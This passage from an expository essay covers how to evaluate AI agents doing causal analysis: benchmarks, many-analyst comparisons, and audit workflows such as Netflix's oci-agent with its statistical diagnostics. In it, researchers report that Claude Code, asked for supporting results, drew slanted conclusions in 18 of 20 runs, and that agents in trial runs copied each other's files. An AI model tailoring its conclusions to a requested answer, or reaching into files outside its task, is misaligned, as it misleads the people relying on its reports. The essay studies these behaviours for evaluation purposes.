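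Sawarni and colleagues avoid some of this by stating which group they want the effect for and by checking whether the estimate falls in the reference's interval. But their questions contain hints, because an evaluator who words a question more precisely does more of the identification for the agent.

The data file can also contain hints. *InterveneBench* (2026) criticises CauSciBench for supplying the data in advance and leaving out the design of the assumptions. The description for the Card query lists only eight variables, including whether the county has a four-year college. Someone had to think of collecting that variable when the study began, but the agent only has to work out why it is included.

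Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that using a single reference is a limitation and suggest that later benchmarks could accept several specifications. This would be a clear improvement, because competent analysts often make different choices with the same data. Until then, an evaluator should read the agent's reasons before counting a mismatch as a mistake.

### When the published answer is wrong

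Some published numbers don't follow from the authors' own code and data. Kohler and colleagues started with 109 papers from the Institute for Replication, of which 59 reproduced perfectly. A perfect reproduction only shows that the authors did the calculation they described, so the analyst in world B would have passed that check.

Evaluators can reply that they don't have to use every paper. Sawarni and colleagues kept only studies with a clear and defensible design and enough documentation to reconstruct the analysis. They drew them from three projects in which other researchers had already reanalysed the data. They also supply their own estimation script for each query, so the key doesn't depend on the original authors' code. (They used AI to generate these scripts, and take responsibility for any errors.)

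This selection should remove many of the worst keys, but it also removes the hardest questions. Researchers rarely publish a study that concludes its data can't answer the question, and such a study would have no estimate to use as a key. A benchmark built from successful studies therefore can't test whether an agent declines unanswerable questions, which several agents in CausalDS often failed to do.

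Another problem arises if agents become better than the studies they are marked against. An agent that corrected a real flaw in a published design would lose marks, and its score would look the same as the score of an agent that had made a mistake.

### When the model has read the paper

Published studies are the kind of text language models are trained on. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for evaluations that prevent such leaks, so that nobody mistakes memory for reasoning. It also acknowledges that memorised facts can be useful, since most scientific studies involve some variables whose relationships are already known.

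To check whether memory explained their results, Kohler and colleagues used ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five from before the models' August 2025 training cutoff and five from after it. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 did significantly worse on the newer papers, and if anything both did slightly better. Kohler and colleagues caution that the sample is small and that later stages of training could still have exposed the models to the results.

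The finding is reassuring about reproduction, but memory wouldn't help much there, because the agent has to write code that calculates each number from the data, and Kohler and colleagues searched the code for results that the agent had typed in. Memory could help far more in a test of choosing a design. An agent that remembers that Card used nearby colleges as an instrument already has the hardest part of the specification, and can calculate the rest from the data without recalling his estimate of 0.132. The textbook queries are especially vulnerable, because teachers and students have discussed them online for years.

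An evaluator could repeat the before-and-after comparison with queries that don't specify the study design. She would need recent studies, and each batch would be useful only for models whose training ended before the papers came out.

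## Agreement among many analysts

A published study usually comes from one team, and another competent team might have analysed the same data differently. In a many-analysts study, organisers give many teams the same question and data, have them work separately, and measure how far their answers differ. Agents make such studies much cheaper, because an evaluator can run the same agent a hundred times. She can measure how far the answers differ without knowing the true effect, but what she can conclude from the differences is less obvious.

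### 146 teams and one immigration policy

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 research teams use a large US census survey to estimate how much Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed eligible people's chance of working full-time. DACA, a US policy that began in 2012, lets some people who came to the country illegally as children stay and work. The organisers told the teams that no earlier study was the "right answer".

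Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. In Task 1, it could choose almost everything. In Task 2, the organisers defined a treated group and a comparison group, and the teams compared how full-time work changed in the two. Task 3 was the same except that the organisers supplied data they had already cleaned. The estimated effects, in percentage points, were:

| | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
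|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | −4.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 66 |
| Task 2 | −39 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 85 |
| Task 3 | −81 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 65 |

The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 3.7 points in Task 1, 4.3 in Task 2 and 2.7 in Task 3. Agreement got slightly worse in Task 2 because some teams didn't fully follow the prescribed design. A team that followed it exactly should have ended up with about 17,400 records, but more than three quarters of the teams had more than that, and one had 12.6 million. Cleaning data sounds like clerical work, yet the estimates came closest together once the organisers had done it for everyone. (The fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant, because the extreme estimates remained.)

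Two thirds of the teams, chosen at random, also reviewed each other's work in pairs. The reviews had no detectable effect on the estimates, although most teams chose not to revise.

### Agents on the same tasks

Serafin Grundl (2026) compared AI agents with these human teams. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), an account by a company that sells assessment software, reports that the agents got the same data, instructions and three tasks as the teams. The three agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both running in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code.

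Agents and humans generally had similar median estimates, according to Grundl's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. But the human estimates had wider tails, meaning that more of them were extreme. Repeated runs of the same model differed substantially and, according to RM Compare, sometimes disagreed on the sign of the effect.

Many of the extreme human estimates must be mistakes. In Task 3, almost every team had the same records, yet the estimates ran from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 65. No work permit could plausibly change full-time employment that much. Some may be errors in reporting rather than analysis, since the organisers took the estimates from a survey and didn't check them against the teams' code. Either way, the wider tails of the human estimates suggest that the agents made fewer gross errors. Several of the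 Codex scripts in the 2016 competition did contain gross errors, but Codex wrote them without seeing any data.

The similar medians show that the agents typically do about what economists typically do. They are weaker evidence that either group is right.

### What a ranking by models can show

Grundl also had AI models rank the submissions. Each time, the model read the code and write-ups of four submissions, one from each of the three agents and one from a human team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each reviewed the same 300 groups of four. All three produced the same average ranking: GPT-5.4 first, then GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human teams.

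Favouritism towards a reviewer's own model doesn't explain this. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked its own model's work behind both OpenAI agents, and Gemini, which had no submission of its own, gave the same order. However, the reviewers might all prefer the kind of report that language models write. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) gives an example from peer review, in which a model classed 74% of one AI reviewer's reviews as careful reasoning, compared with 21% of human reviews. The AI reviews were also longer, and length accounted for most of the difference. According to the paper, the comparison doesn't establish which reviewers are more competent.

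The human teams also had less reason to write at length. In the original study, peer reviewers saw each team's answers to the organisers' survey and a brief write-up, usually with a regression table. The $2,000 payment depended on finishing, not on quality. If Grundl's reviewers read those write-ups, they were comparing short summaries with full reports.

A ranking can still be informative when nobody knows the true effect. A reviewer that reads the code may notice a comparison group that doesn't match the instructions, or a control variable that DACA affected. These are faults whatever the true effect is. An evaluator would need to test the reviewers on work with known errors to know how much weight to give the ranking. Even a reliable reviewer could only rank the analyses by their visible quality. In world B, it would rank a well-documented estimate of ten points above a sloppy one, although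 both would be wrong by ten points.

### Forty runs on a question about immigration

In an earlier many-analysts study, Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as government help with jobs, housing or health care. The teams all had the same international survey data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

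Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), 20 times each. They compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Most teams and runs tried several specifications, each a complete set of choices such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and what to control for.

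| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of specifications per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Estimates whose interval includes zero | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly negative estimates | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Median similarity of two specifications | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 (all teams) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

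The similarity score is the number of choices two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each contains ten choices and they share seven, the score is 7/13, or 0.54.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeds it. That seems too generous to Codex, which tried about as many specifications as the humans, but much more similar ones. Claude Code tried three times as many specifications as the humans, and they were about as varied as the humans'.

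The agents also had habits that the humans didn't share. Claude Code's main specification put the number of immigrants in a country and the number of recent arrivals into the same regression, which none of the 342 human specifications did. If including both is a poor choice, running Claude Code another 20 times won't reveal that, because the new runs will probably include both too.

On most outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the humans'. Both agents differed from the humans in the same direction on a scale that combines the separate policies. The agreement isn't fully independent evidence, though, because the agents could search the web, where the human results had been public for years.

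### Asking for a conclusion

Alizadeh and colleagues then tried two slanted prompts. One told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The other told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis was:

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
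|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had little effect. The small increases could be due to chance, and each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Among the human teams, estimates averaged −0.013 for those with anti-immigration views and −0.001 for those with neutral views.

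Asking Claude Code for results that supported the hypothesis changed its conclusions far more than its estimates. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance, while the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. An evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have missed this change, and one who read only the conclusions would have seen 18 of 20 runs agree without seeing that the prompt was the reason.

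Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six effects being negative and statistically significant. Under this prompt, 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs found support. Twelve of the 20 had plans without a decision rule, and at least ten of those found support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have found support. Under the neutral prompt, only two of the nine runs without a rule found support.

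Claude Code was following its instructions, so whoever wrote them is partly at fault. The report could mislead a reader who hasn't seen the prompt. A company's request will often fall between the two prompts, such as when a manager asks an agent to "show that the game improves retention". An evaluator can test whether the wording affects the results by running the same analysis with neutral and slanted requests, then comparing the estimates and written conclusions.

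### One choice behind most of the disagreement

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent analysed ten years of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and answered six questions about how the market had changed.

These questions are not about treatment effects. They ask what happened to trading volume, for example, and not what would have happened under some other policy. Hidden confounding is therefore not an issue, and the disagreement comes from how the agents measured and modelled the trends. Gao and Xiao calculated how much of the variance in the estimates a single choice could explain:

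| What the agents measured | Most important choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | Which measure | 62% |
| Volatility | Logarithms or original units | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
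| Realized spread (what a dealer earns on a trade after the price moves) | How to weight trades | 14% |

The agents disagreed about whether volume rose or fell because "volume" can mean either the dollar value traded or the number of shares traded. Agents that measured it in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right. For example, if 100 million shares trade at $200 one year and 95 million trade at $222 the next, the number of shares falls by 5%, but their value rises by about 5%, from $20 billion to about $21.1 billion. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 across all agents.

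The bottom three rows show that a single choice doesn't always explain so much. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also studied groups of AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* and, according to Gao and Xiao, also traced the disagreement to identifiable choices.

Gao and Xiao next gave each agent a written review by another AI and let it revise. Many did, and 42% changed their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly narrowed or widened, because the agents were no more likely to move towards the median than away from it. The result was similar for the human teams in the DACA study.

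After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same kind of measure. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good reason to prefer one measure, most of the switches should have gone in one direction, so the agents don't seem to have been persuaded by an argument. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports. In trial runs, agents had found and copied each other's files, so the experimenters had to isolate them.

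### Why a hundred analysts can agree and be wrong

Suppose that each analyst's estimate is the true effect τ plus two errors. The first, b, is the same for everyone, perhaps because nobody recorded an important confounder. The second, eᵢ, is analyst i's own error. These individual errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation s:

estimate of analyst i = τ + b + eᵢ

If ē is the average of the individual errors, the average of n estimates misses the truth by b + ē. Its mean squared error is:

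E[(b + ē)²] = b² + 2b·E[ē] + E[ē²] = b² + s²/n

The middle term is zero because the individual errors average zero. More analysts reduce the last term, but they do nothing to b². With b = 5, s = 2 and n = 100, the mean squared error is 25 + 4/100 = 25.04, almost all of it from the shared bias. The table gives the square root, which is in the same units as the effect:

| Number of analysts | Typical error with no shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 5 |
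|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.39 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.04 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

If the true effect is zero, the hundred analysts will report an average of about 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6 to 5.4, which excludes the true effect. Comparing the estimates with each other can't reveal this error, because b cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another, and their spread depends only on s.

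The organisers of a study can also create agreement by restricting what analysts may do. In the DACA study, the estimates were closest together in Task 3, but the median also rose, from 3.2 points in Task 2 to 5.0. Nobody knows which median is nearer the truth. If the organisers chose a poor comparison group, every team that followed the instructions had the same bias. RM Compare makes a similar point about agents, whose estimates cluster tightly once someone prescribes the design. It adds that the wider spread of human answers leaves more room for a correct outlier. That is possible, although an estimate of −81 points is unlikely to be correct.

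Repeated runs of one model are especially likely to share a bias. Gao and Xiao ran 35 Codex agents on the SPY data, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range of the Codex estimates was only 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. An evaluator who had used only Codex would have seen the agents nearly agree, even though another reasonable measure of volume reverses the answer.

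Using several models helps, but different models can still make the same choices. Sonnet and Opus agents tended to use different measures of market efficiency, yet all 150 Claude agents fitted the same kind of trend line. In a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), 58% of the 164 human teams testing similar hypotheses calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of their instructions may have led the agents to use the trend line.

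### Using disagreement to find the choices that matter

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two agents report effects of 2 and 10 points with narrow intervals, at least one of them is wrong, or they are answering different questions. A person can then look for the analytic choice that explains the difference.

The spread also shows how much uncertainty a single report leaves out. In Task 1 of the DACA study, the median standard error was 0.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval about 2.7 points wide, but the middle half of the teams' estimates covered 3.7 points. Someone who read one typical report would have been far too confident in its estimate. The interval accounts for chance in who answered the survey, but not for differences in how teams cleaned the data. Menkveld and colleagues call the uncertainty from such differences nonstandard error.

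Running 150 agents to find the important choices is wasteful, since most of them rediscover the same few. Gao and Xiao therefore built a system in which one agent lists the choices in a published analysis and the alternatives to each. A second agent judges which alternatives are defensible, and a third runs combinations of those that seem most consequential. They tried it on ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 each. For each paper, they calculated the share of specifications that had the same sign as the published estimate and the share that were also statistically significant.

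The signs of the estimates were more robust than their statistical significance. In one paper, 95% of the specifications kept the published sign, but only 3% also gave a statistically significant estimate. In another paper, the published conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Readers of that paper can therefore focus their debate on which definition better fits the question.

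These percentages depend on which alternatives the first agent proposed and which ones the second agent accepted, so they are not the probability that a conclusion is true. In the paper where only 3% of specifications were significant, the second agent had rejected the original method of calculating standard errors, which the authors might be able to defend. Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automatic verdicts. The system also can't adjust for a variable that nobody recorded. For the game in world B, every combination of choices would leave out enthusiasm, so the ten-point effect could appear in all of them.

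## Auditing the analysis: diagnostics, critics and reproducible notebooks

An evaluator can do a process audit, which checks how the agent produced a single estimate, instead of comparing many analyses. The evaluator examines whom the agent compared, whether the two groups were alike, and how much the estimate moves when an assumption changes.

Netflix released oci-agent as open-source software in June 2026. In its announcement, quoted in InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, the company proposed combining process audits with human oversight to evaluate agents on tasks without ground truth. According to Chou and colleagues, the workflow has run more than 100 analyses a month at Netflix since its release.

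### From a plan to a graded report

A person, called the principal, is accountable for the result. Two software roles do the rest: the actor runs the analysis and the critic reviews it. An analysis goes through these steps:

1. The principal writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the likely confounders.
2. The actor turns the plan into a specification, uses it to fill in the settings of a notebook template, and runs the notebook. A notebook is a document that holds code together with its output.
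3. The critic reads the output and grades it as not satisfactory, satisfactory with caveats, or fully satisfactory. It also lists gaps and suggests changes to the specification.
4. The actor can run the analysis again with those changes.
5. The principal reads the notebook and the critic's report, and decides whether to trust the estimate.

Chou and colleagues argue that calling tested statistical libraries from a notebook saves work, keeps the code short enough for a person to review, and lets the principal re-run the code to see where a number came from.

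The agents upload each executed notebook to a file store and keep every version of their reports. Each artifact lets a reviewer check something different:

| Artifact | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the principal asked for the right comparison and listed the important confounders |
| Specification | Whether the actor followed the plan |
| Executed notebook | Whether the code produces the reported number, and which diagnostics failed |
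| Critic's report | Which weaknesses the critic noticed |
| Earlier versions | What changed between the first estimate and the last |

Earlier versions of the notebook may be the most useful evidence for catching an agent that kept adjusting its analysis until it got the answer someone wanted, because the final version alone doesn't show the previous attempts.

Chou and colleagues leave the choice of control variables to people because it can depend on knowledge absent from a model's training data. The workflow therefore relies heavily on the principal to think of a confounder such as enthusiasm when she writes the plan.

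The principal also has to interpret some results using knowledge that isn't in the notebook. In one Netflix case, a principal wanted to compare two related treatments, A and B. B had a significant positive effect on retention by itself, but the effect shrank towards insignificance once the model also included A. Chou and colleagues conclude that part of B's apparent effect probably reflects its correlation with A. That is reasonable if A comes first or if the two just occur together. But if B leads members to do more of A, the joint model leaves out the part of B's effect that comes through A, just as adjusting for later viewing hid most of the game's effect. The two coefficients would look the same in either case, so the principal has to know how the treatments relate.

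### Describing the experiment first

Netflix's method starts with target trial emulation, the approach from medicine in which the analyst first describes the experiment she would like to run. For the game, she might write:

- **Who enters:** members who are subscribed on 1 March and have never played.
- **What they are assigned to do:** play at least once in March, or not play.
- **What counts as the outcome:** whether they are still subscribed two months after March ends.

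This description rules out some mistakes. The control variables have to describe members as they were before 1 March, because an experimenter couldn't balance the groups on something that hadn't happened yet. Both groups also have to be followed from the same point.

To see why the starting point matters, suppose the game has no effect. Of 1,000 members, 100 cancel on 2 March, before any of them has tried it. Half of the other 900 play, and 90% of each half stay. If an analyst counts everyone who never played as a non-player, 405 of 550 non-players stay, or 74%, compared with 90% of players. The game seems to raise retention by 16 percentage points only because people who had already left couldn't play. In an experiment, those 100 members would have been split between the two groups. The analyst can avoid the error here by comparing only members still subscribed at the end of March, but she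 would then miss any effect on cancellations during the month.

*Increasing the Utility of Real-World Data to Inform Public Health Decision Making* describes pandemic studies whose researchers fixed the question in advance. For a study comparing treatments, they emulated a hypothetical trial and drew causal graphs to identify potential confounders.

However, describing a trial doesn't randomize anything. Even with a perfect description, the analyst of world B would be comparing enthusiasts with everyone else.

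### An estimator with two chances to be right

For a treatment that people either get or don't, the notebook uses augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It fits two outcome models, μ₁ and μ₀, which predict a person's outcome with and without treatment. Another model estimates the propensity score, e. It then gives each person i a score:

φᵢ = μ₁(Xᵢ) − μ₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ − μ₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))

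The estimated ATE is the average of these scores. The first two terms give the effect that the outcome models predict. The other two correct that prediction using the difference between each person's actual and predicted outcomes. People who got a treatment that was unlikely for them get more weight in the correction, because they represent many similar people who didn't get it.

Suppose the company in world B has recorded enthusiasm, so the right answer is zero, but the outcome models leave enthusiasm out. They predict that everyone has a 90% chance of staying if they play and an 80% chance if they don't, a difference of 10 points. The propensity model uses enthusiasm and correctly gives enthusiasts a 75% chance of playing and the others a 25% chance.

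Among the players, 7,500 enthusiasts stayed at a rate of 95%, which is 5 points above the prediction, and 2,500 others stayed at 75%, which is 15 points below it. The correction for players is:

(7,500 × 0.05 / 0.75 − 2,500 × 0.15 / 0.25) / 20,000 = (500 − 1,500) / 20,000 = −0.05

The same sum for non-players gives +0.05, which the formula subtracts. The estimate is therefore 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 points, which is correct even though the outcome models were wrong.

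| Which models use enthusiasm | Predicted effect | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity model only | 10 points | −10 points | 0 |
| Outcome models only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |

Statisticians call AIPW doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome models or the propensity model is correct. The bottom row shows world B as the company recorded it, with no column for enthusiasm.

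### Balance and overlap

The notebook also runs diagnostics. The first asks whether the treated and untreated groups have similar covariates, usually after weighting. For each covariate, it calculates a standardized difference:

standardized difference = (mean among treated − mean among untreated) / standard deviation

If players watched 10 hours a week before the game came out and non-players watched 8, with a standard deviation of 8 hours, the standardized difference is 0.25. Netflix's threshold is 0.2, so this covariate fails. If a covariate fails after weighting, the adjustment hasn't made the groups comparable, perhaps because the propensity model is poor.

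Even a recorded covariate can still bias the estimate after passing the balance check. Suppose that after weighting, 54.5% of players and 45.5% of non-players are enthusiasts. The standardized difference is about 0.18, so the check passes. But enthusiasts stay at a rate 20 points higher than the others, so the remaining imbalance adds 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 points to a simple comparison of the weighted groups. The outcome models may remove some of this bias. A covariate can also have the same average in both groups but a different distribution. If every player watches 9 hours a week, while half of the non-players watch 4 and half watch 14, both groups average 9 hours.

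The overlap check tests whether everyone had a realistic chance of being in either group. Netflix looks for propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, the estimate can depend on very few people. If 10,000 members each had a 0.1% chance of playing the game, about ten played, and each of them represents 1,000 members in the estimate. If one of the ten cancels because she lost her job, the estimated retention for all 10,000, had they played, falls by 10 percentage points.

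When overlap is poor, the workflow trims the data by dropping people whose scores are outside the range. This usually makes the estimate more stable, but it also changes which people the estimate applies to, as in the job-training example. Chou and colleagues call the new quantity the average treatment effect in the overlap population, or ATO, and require the critic to point out the change.

### An outcome that the treatment can't have changed

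Balance and overlap checks use only recorded covariates, so they cannot detect an unrecorded confounder. A placebo outcome, such as the men's earnings before job training began, can sometimes reveal one because the treatment's true effect on that outcome is zero.

Suppose the company in the game example also recorded who opened its newsletter in the month before the game came out. In world B, 60% of enthusiasts opened it, compared with 20% of the others. The game can't have influenced this, but the players and non-players differ:

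- **Players:** 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%
- **Non-players:** 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

The analysis finds a 20-point "effect" of the game on the open rate of an earlier month's newsletter. In world A, where players and non-players started out equally loyal, this gap would not exist if only loyalty influenced who opened the newsletter. The extra column therefore gives an agent evidence about which world it is in that the retention figures alone could not provide.

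The agent could adjust for newsletter opens, but they are a poor measure of enthusiasm. Comparing openers with openers and non-openers with non-openers reduces the estimated effect on retention only from 10 points to about 8.7. In this example, the newsletter column is much more useful for detecting the bias than for removing it, and the agent can't use the column as a test after adjusting for it.

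A placebo test can also mislead. If enthusiasts were no more likely than anyone else to open newsletters, the test would pass in world B. If people who like games also like newsletters for a reason unrelated to retention, the test could fail even when the main estimate is sound. An agent that picks its own placebo after seeing the data could choose one that passes, so the principal should name the placebo in the plan. *Objective study validity diagnostics* likewise recommends that analysts in health research specify their diagnostics in advance.

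### Using many placebos to measure the bias

Health researchers call placebo outcomes negative controls, and they sometimes use dozens at once. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes an example from Schuemie and colleagues, who compared the adverse effects of dabigatran and warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. They used ingrown nails as one negative control, because neither drug should cause them. If patients on one drug had appeared to get more ingrown nails, the cause would have had to be something other than the drugs.

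One such result could be due to chance, but many together show how far off the whole analysis tends to be. *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones*, a study of a group of antibiotics, used 45 conditions that the researchers believed the drugs didn't cause. They ran the same analysis on each and treated any departure from zero effect as an estimate of the error. The spread of these errors is called the empirical null distribution, because it shows what results the analysis produces when there is no true effect.

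Researchers can then calibrate the main result, which means judging it against that distribution instead of against zero. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* gives the calculation. Suppose the errors on the negative controls have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the main estimate has standard error s. The calibrated test statistic is:

z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

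For example, suppose a drug appears to raise the risk of a side effect by 42%, which is 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.10. The usual statistic is 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5, which would happen by chance only about twice in 10,000 studies if the drug had no effect. But suppose the negative controls show an average error of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The calibrated statistic is:

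z = (0.35 − 0.10) / √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.25 / 0.18 = 1.39

A result at least this high would occur about 8% of the time if there were no effect, so the evidence is much weaker than it first seemed. Unlimited data would reduce s to zero but raise the statistic only to 1.67. An ordinary confidence interval keeps shrinking as a biased dataset grows, but the calibrated calculation still includes the uncertainty about bias.

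The method depends on the bias in the main analysis resembling the biases in the negative controls, which is hard to guarantee. For example, doctors may choose between two heart drugs based on a patient's risk of bleeding, which could strongly bias an analysis of bleeding but barely affect an analysis of ingrown nails.

Researchers can also keep the outcome and replace the treatment with exposures that couldn't plausibly affect it, as *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* explains. They use positive controls, for which the effect isn't zero, to calibrate confidence intervals. *Negative controls and how to use them* describes a method that combines a negative control outcome with a negative control exposure to correct the estimate for a hidden confounder. The method requires further assumptions, including that hidden confounders are the only link between the two controls.

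This approach seems especially promising for evaluating agents because it comes close to supplying an answer key for the dataset the agent is analysing. A company could list 40 outcomes that the game can't have affected, have the agent analyse each one, and see how often its 95% intervals contain zero. An agent can easily repeat an analysis 40 times, which would be tedious for a person. The evaluator would need to keep the agent from recognising which outcomes are controls, since the agent could otherwise just answer zero for them. A fixed notebook reduces that risk because it runs the same code on every outcome.

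### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When no suitable placebo exists, an analyst can still use a sensitivity analysis to assess how much hidden confounding it would take to change the conclusion. A common version uses the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

The E-value starts from a risk ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the other's. In the game example, 90% of players and 80% of non-players stayed, so the ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. A hidden confounder has to be linked to both playing and staying to produce such a ratio. If a and b are the strengths of those two links, also measured as risk ratios, the largest ratio that the confounder can create by itself is:

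ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong. Setting a and b equal and solving for the observed risk ratio RR gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.125 + √(1.125 × 0.125) = 1.125 + 0.375 = 1.5

So a confounder could account for the entire gap if its links to playing and staying both had a risk ratio of 1.5, but not if both links were weaker.

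This number is easy to misread because an unrecorded trait's strong link to either playing or retention can make up for a weak link to the other. In world B, 95% of enthusiasts stay and 75% of the others do, a ratio of only 1.27. An analyst who decided that no unrecorded trait could raise retention by a factor of 1.5 might conclude that the effect was real. But enthusiasts make up 75% of players and 25% of non-players, a ratio of 3. The formula gives 3 × 1.27 / (3 + 1.27 − 1) = 1.16, which is more than enough to explain 1.125.

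The E-value also changes if the analyst counts people who left instead of people who stayed. Since 10% of players and 20% of non-players left, non-players were twice as likely to leave, and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. The result from the same 20,000 records can therefore look fragile or fairly robust, depending on which group the analyst counts.

The E-value is 1.5 in both world A and world B. It measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the estimate, but it gives no evidence about whether one exists. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a confounder of that strength is plausible.

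Analysts also use "sensitivity analysis" to mean varying their own choices to see whether the estimate changes. oci-agent can do this easily, for example by repeating an analysis with many trimming ranges. This tests whether the result depends on an arbitrary threshold, but reveals little about hidden confounders, which are missing from the data whichever range the agent uses.

### The retention case

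Chou and colleagues' main real-world example concerns a new kind of entertainment on Netflix, which they call Type X. The principal wanted to know how using it affects retention two months later. Her plan listed possible confounders, including members' earlier use of Type X and of streaming video.

Chou and colleagues first gave the plan to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the workflow. The model fitted a linear regression of retention on Type X use and the controls, a strategy the researchers consider defensible, and wrote a polished report. They then ran the same plan through oci-agent, using the same model, and got an estimate 25% as large.

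The critic had found that most members had a tiny estimated probability of using Type X. Early adopters differ from other members, perhaps because they use Netflix more or are devoted fans of particular titles. InfoQ reports that a placebo test also failed. The workflow followed its instructions for poor overlap and dropped everyone with a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Trimming also changed whose effect the agent was measuring, so the fall to 25% of the first estimate doesn't show that the other 75% was bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Type X raises retention by 2 points among the fifth of members who might plausibly use it, and by 9.5 points among the rest. The average over everyone is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 8 points. An agent that reported 8 points for all members and 2 points for the fifth left after trimming would show the same fall to 25%, with no bias in either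 estimate.

That example probably overstates how much the change of population matters, because the first estimate wasn't a plain average over all members either. Lal and Chou (2025), in *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, explain that regression gives the most weight to people whose treatment is hardest to predict. For a yes-or-no treatment, the average weight is proportional to e(1 − e), where e is the probability of receiving the treatment, so someone with a 50% chance of using Type X counts about 25 times as much as someone with a 1% chance. The regression may therefore already have given more weight to the kind of people the workflow kept.

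Weighting alone can still make an enormous difference. Lal and Chou estimated how members' rate of using another Netflix feature affects their later visits, and two methods with the same controls gave very different answers:

| Method | Estimated effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Regression | 0.021 |
| A version of AIPW that groups usage into five levels | 0.788 |

They attribute the difference to how the methods weight different levels of use. Most members didn't use the feature at all, and the AIPW estimate mainly reflects the large benefit of going from no use to a little. The regression gives more weight to heavier users, among whom further use was associated with fewer visits. AIPW, the more careful method, gave the larger estimate here, so an evaluator can't assume that the smaller of two estimates is less biased.

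The regression and the notebook may also have used different units. InfoQ describes the Type X treatment as the number of days a member used it. If the regression measured the effect of each extra day while the notebook compared some use with none, the two estimates wouldn't be directly comparable.

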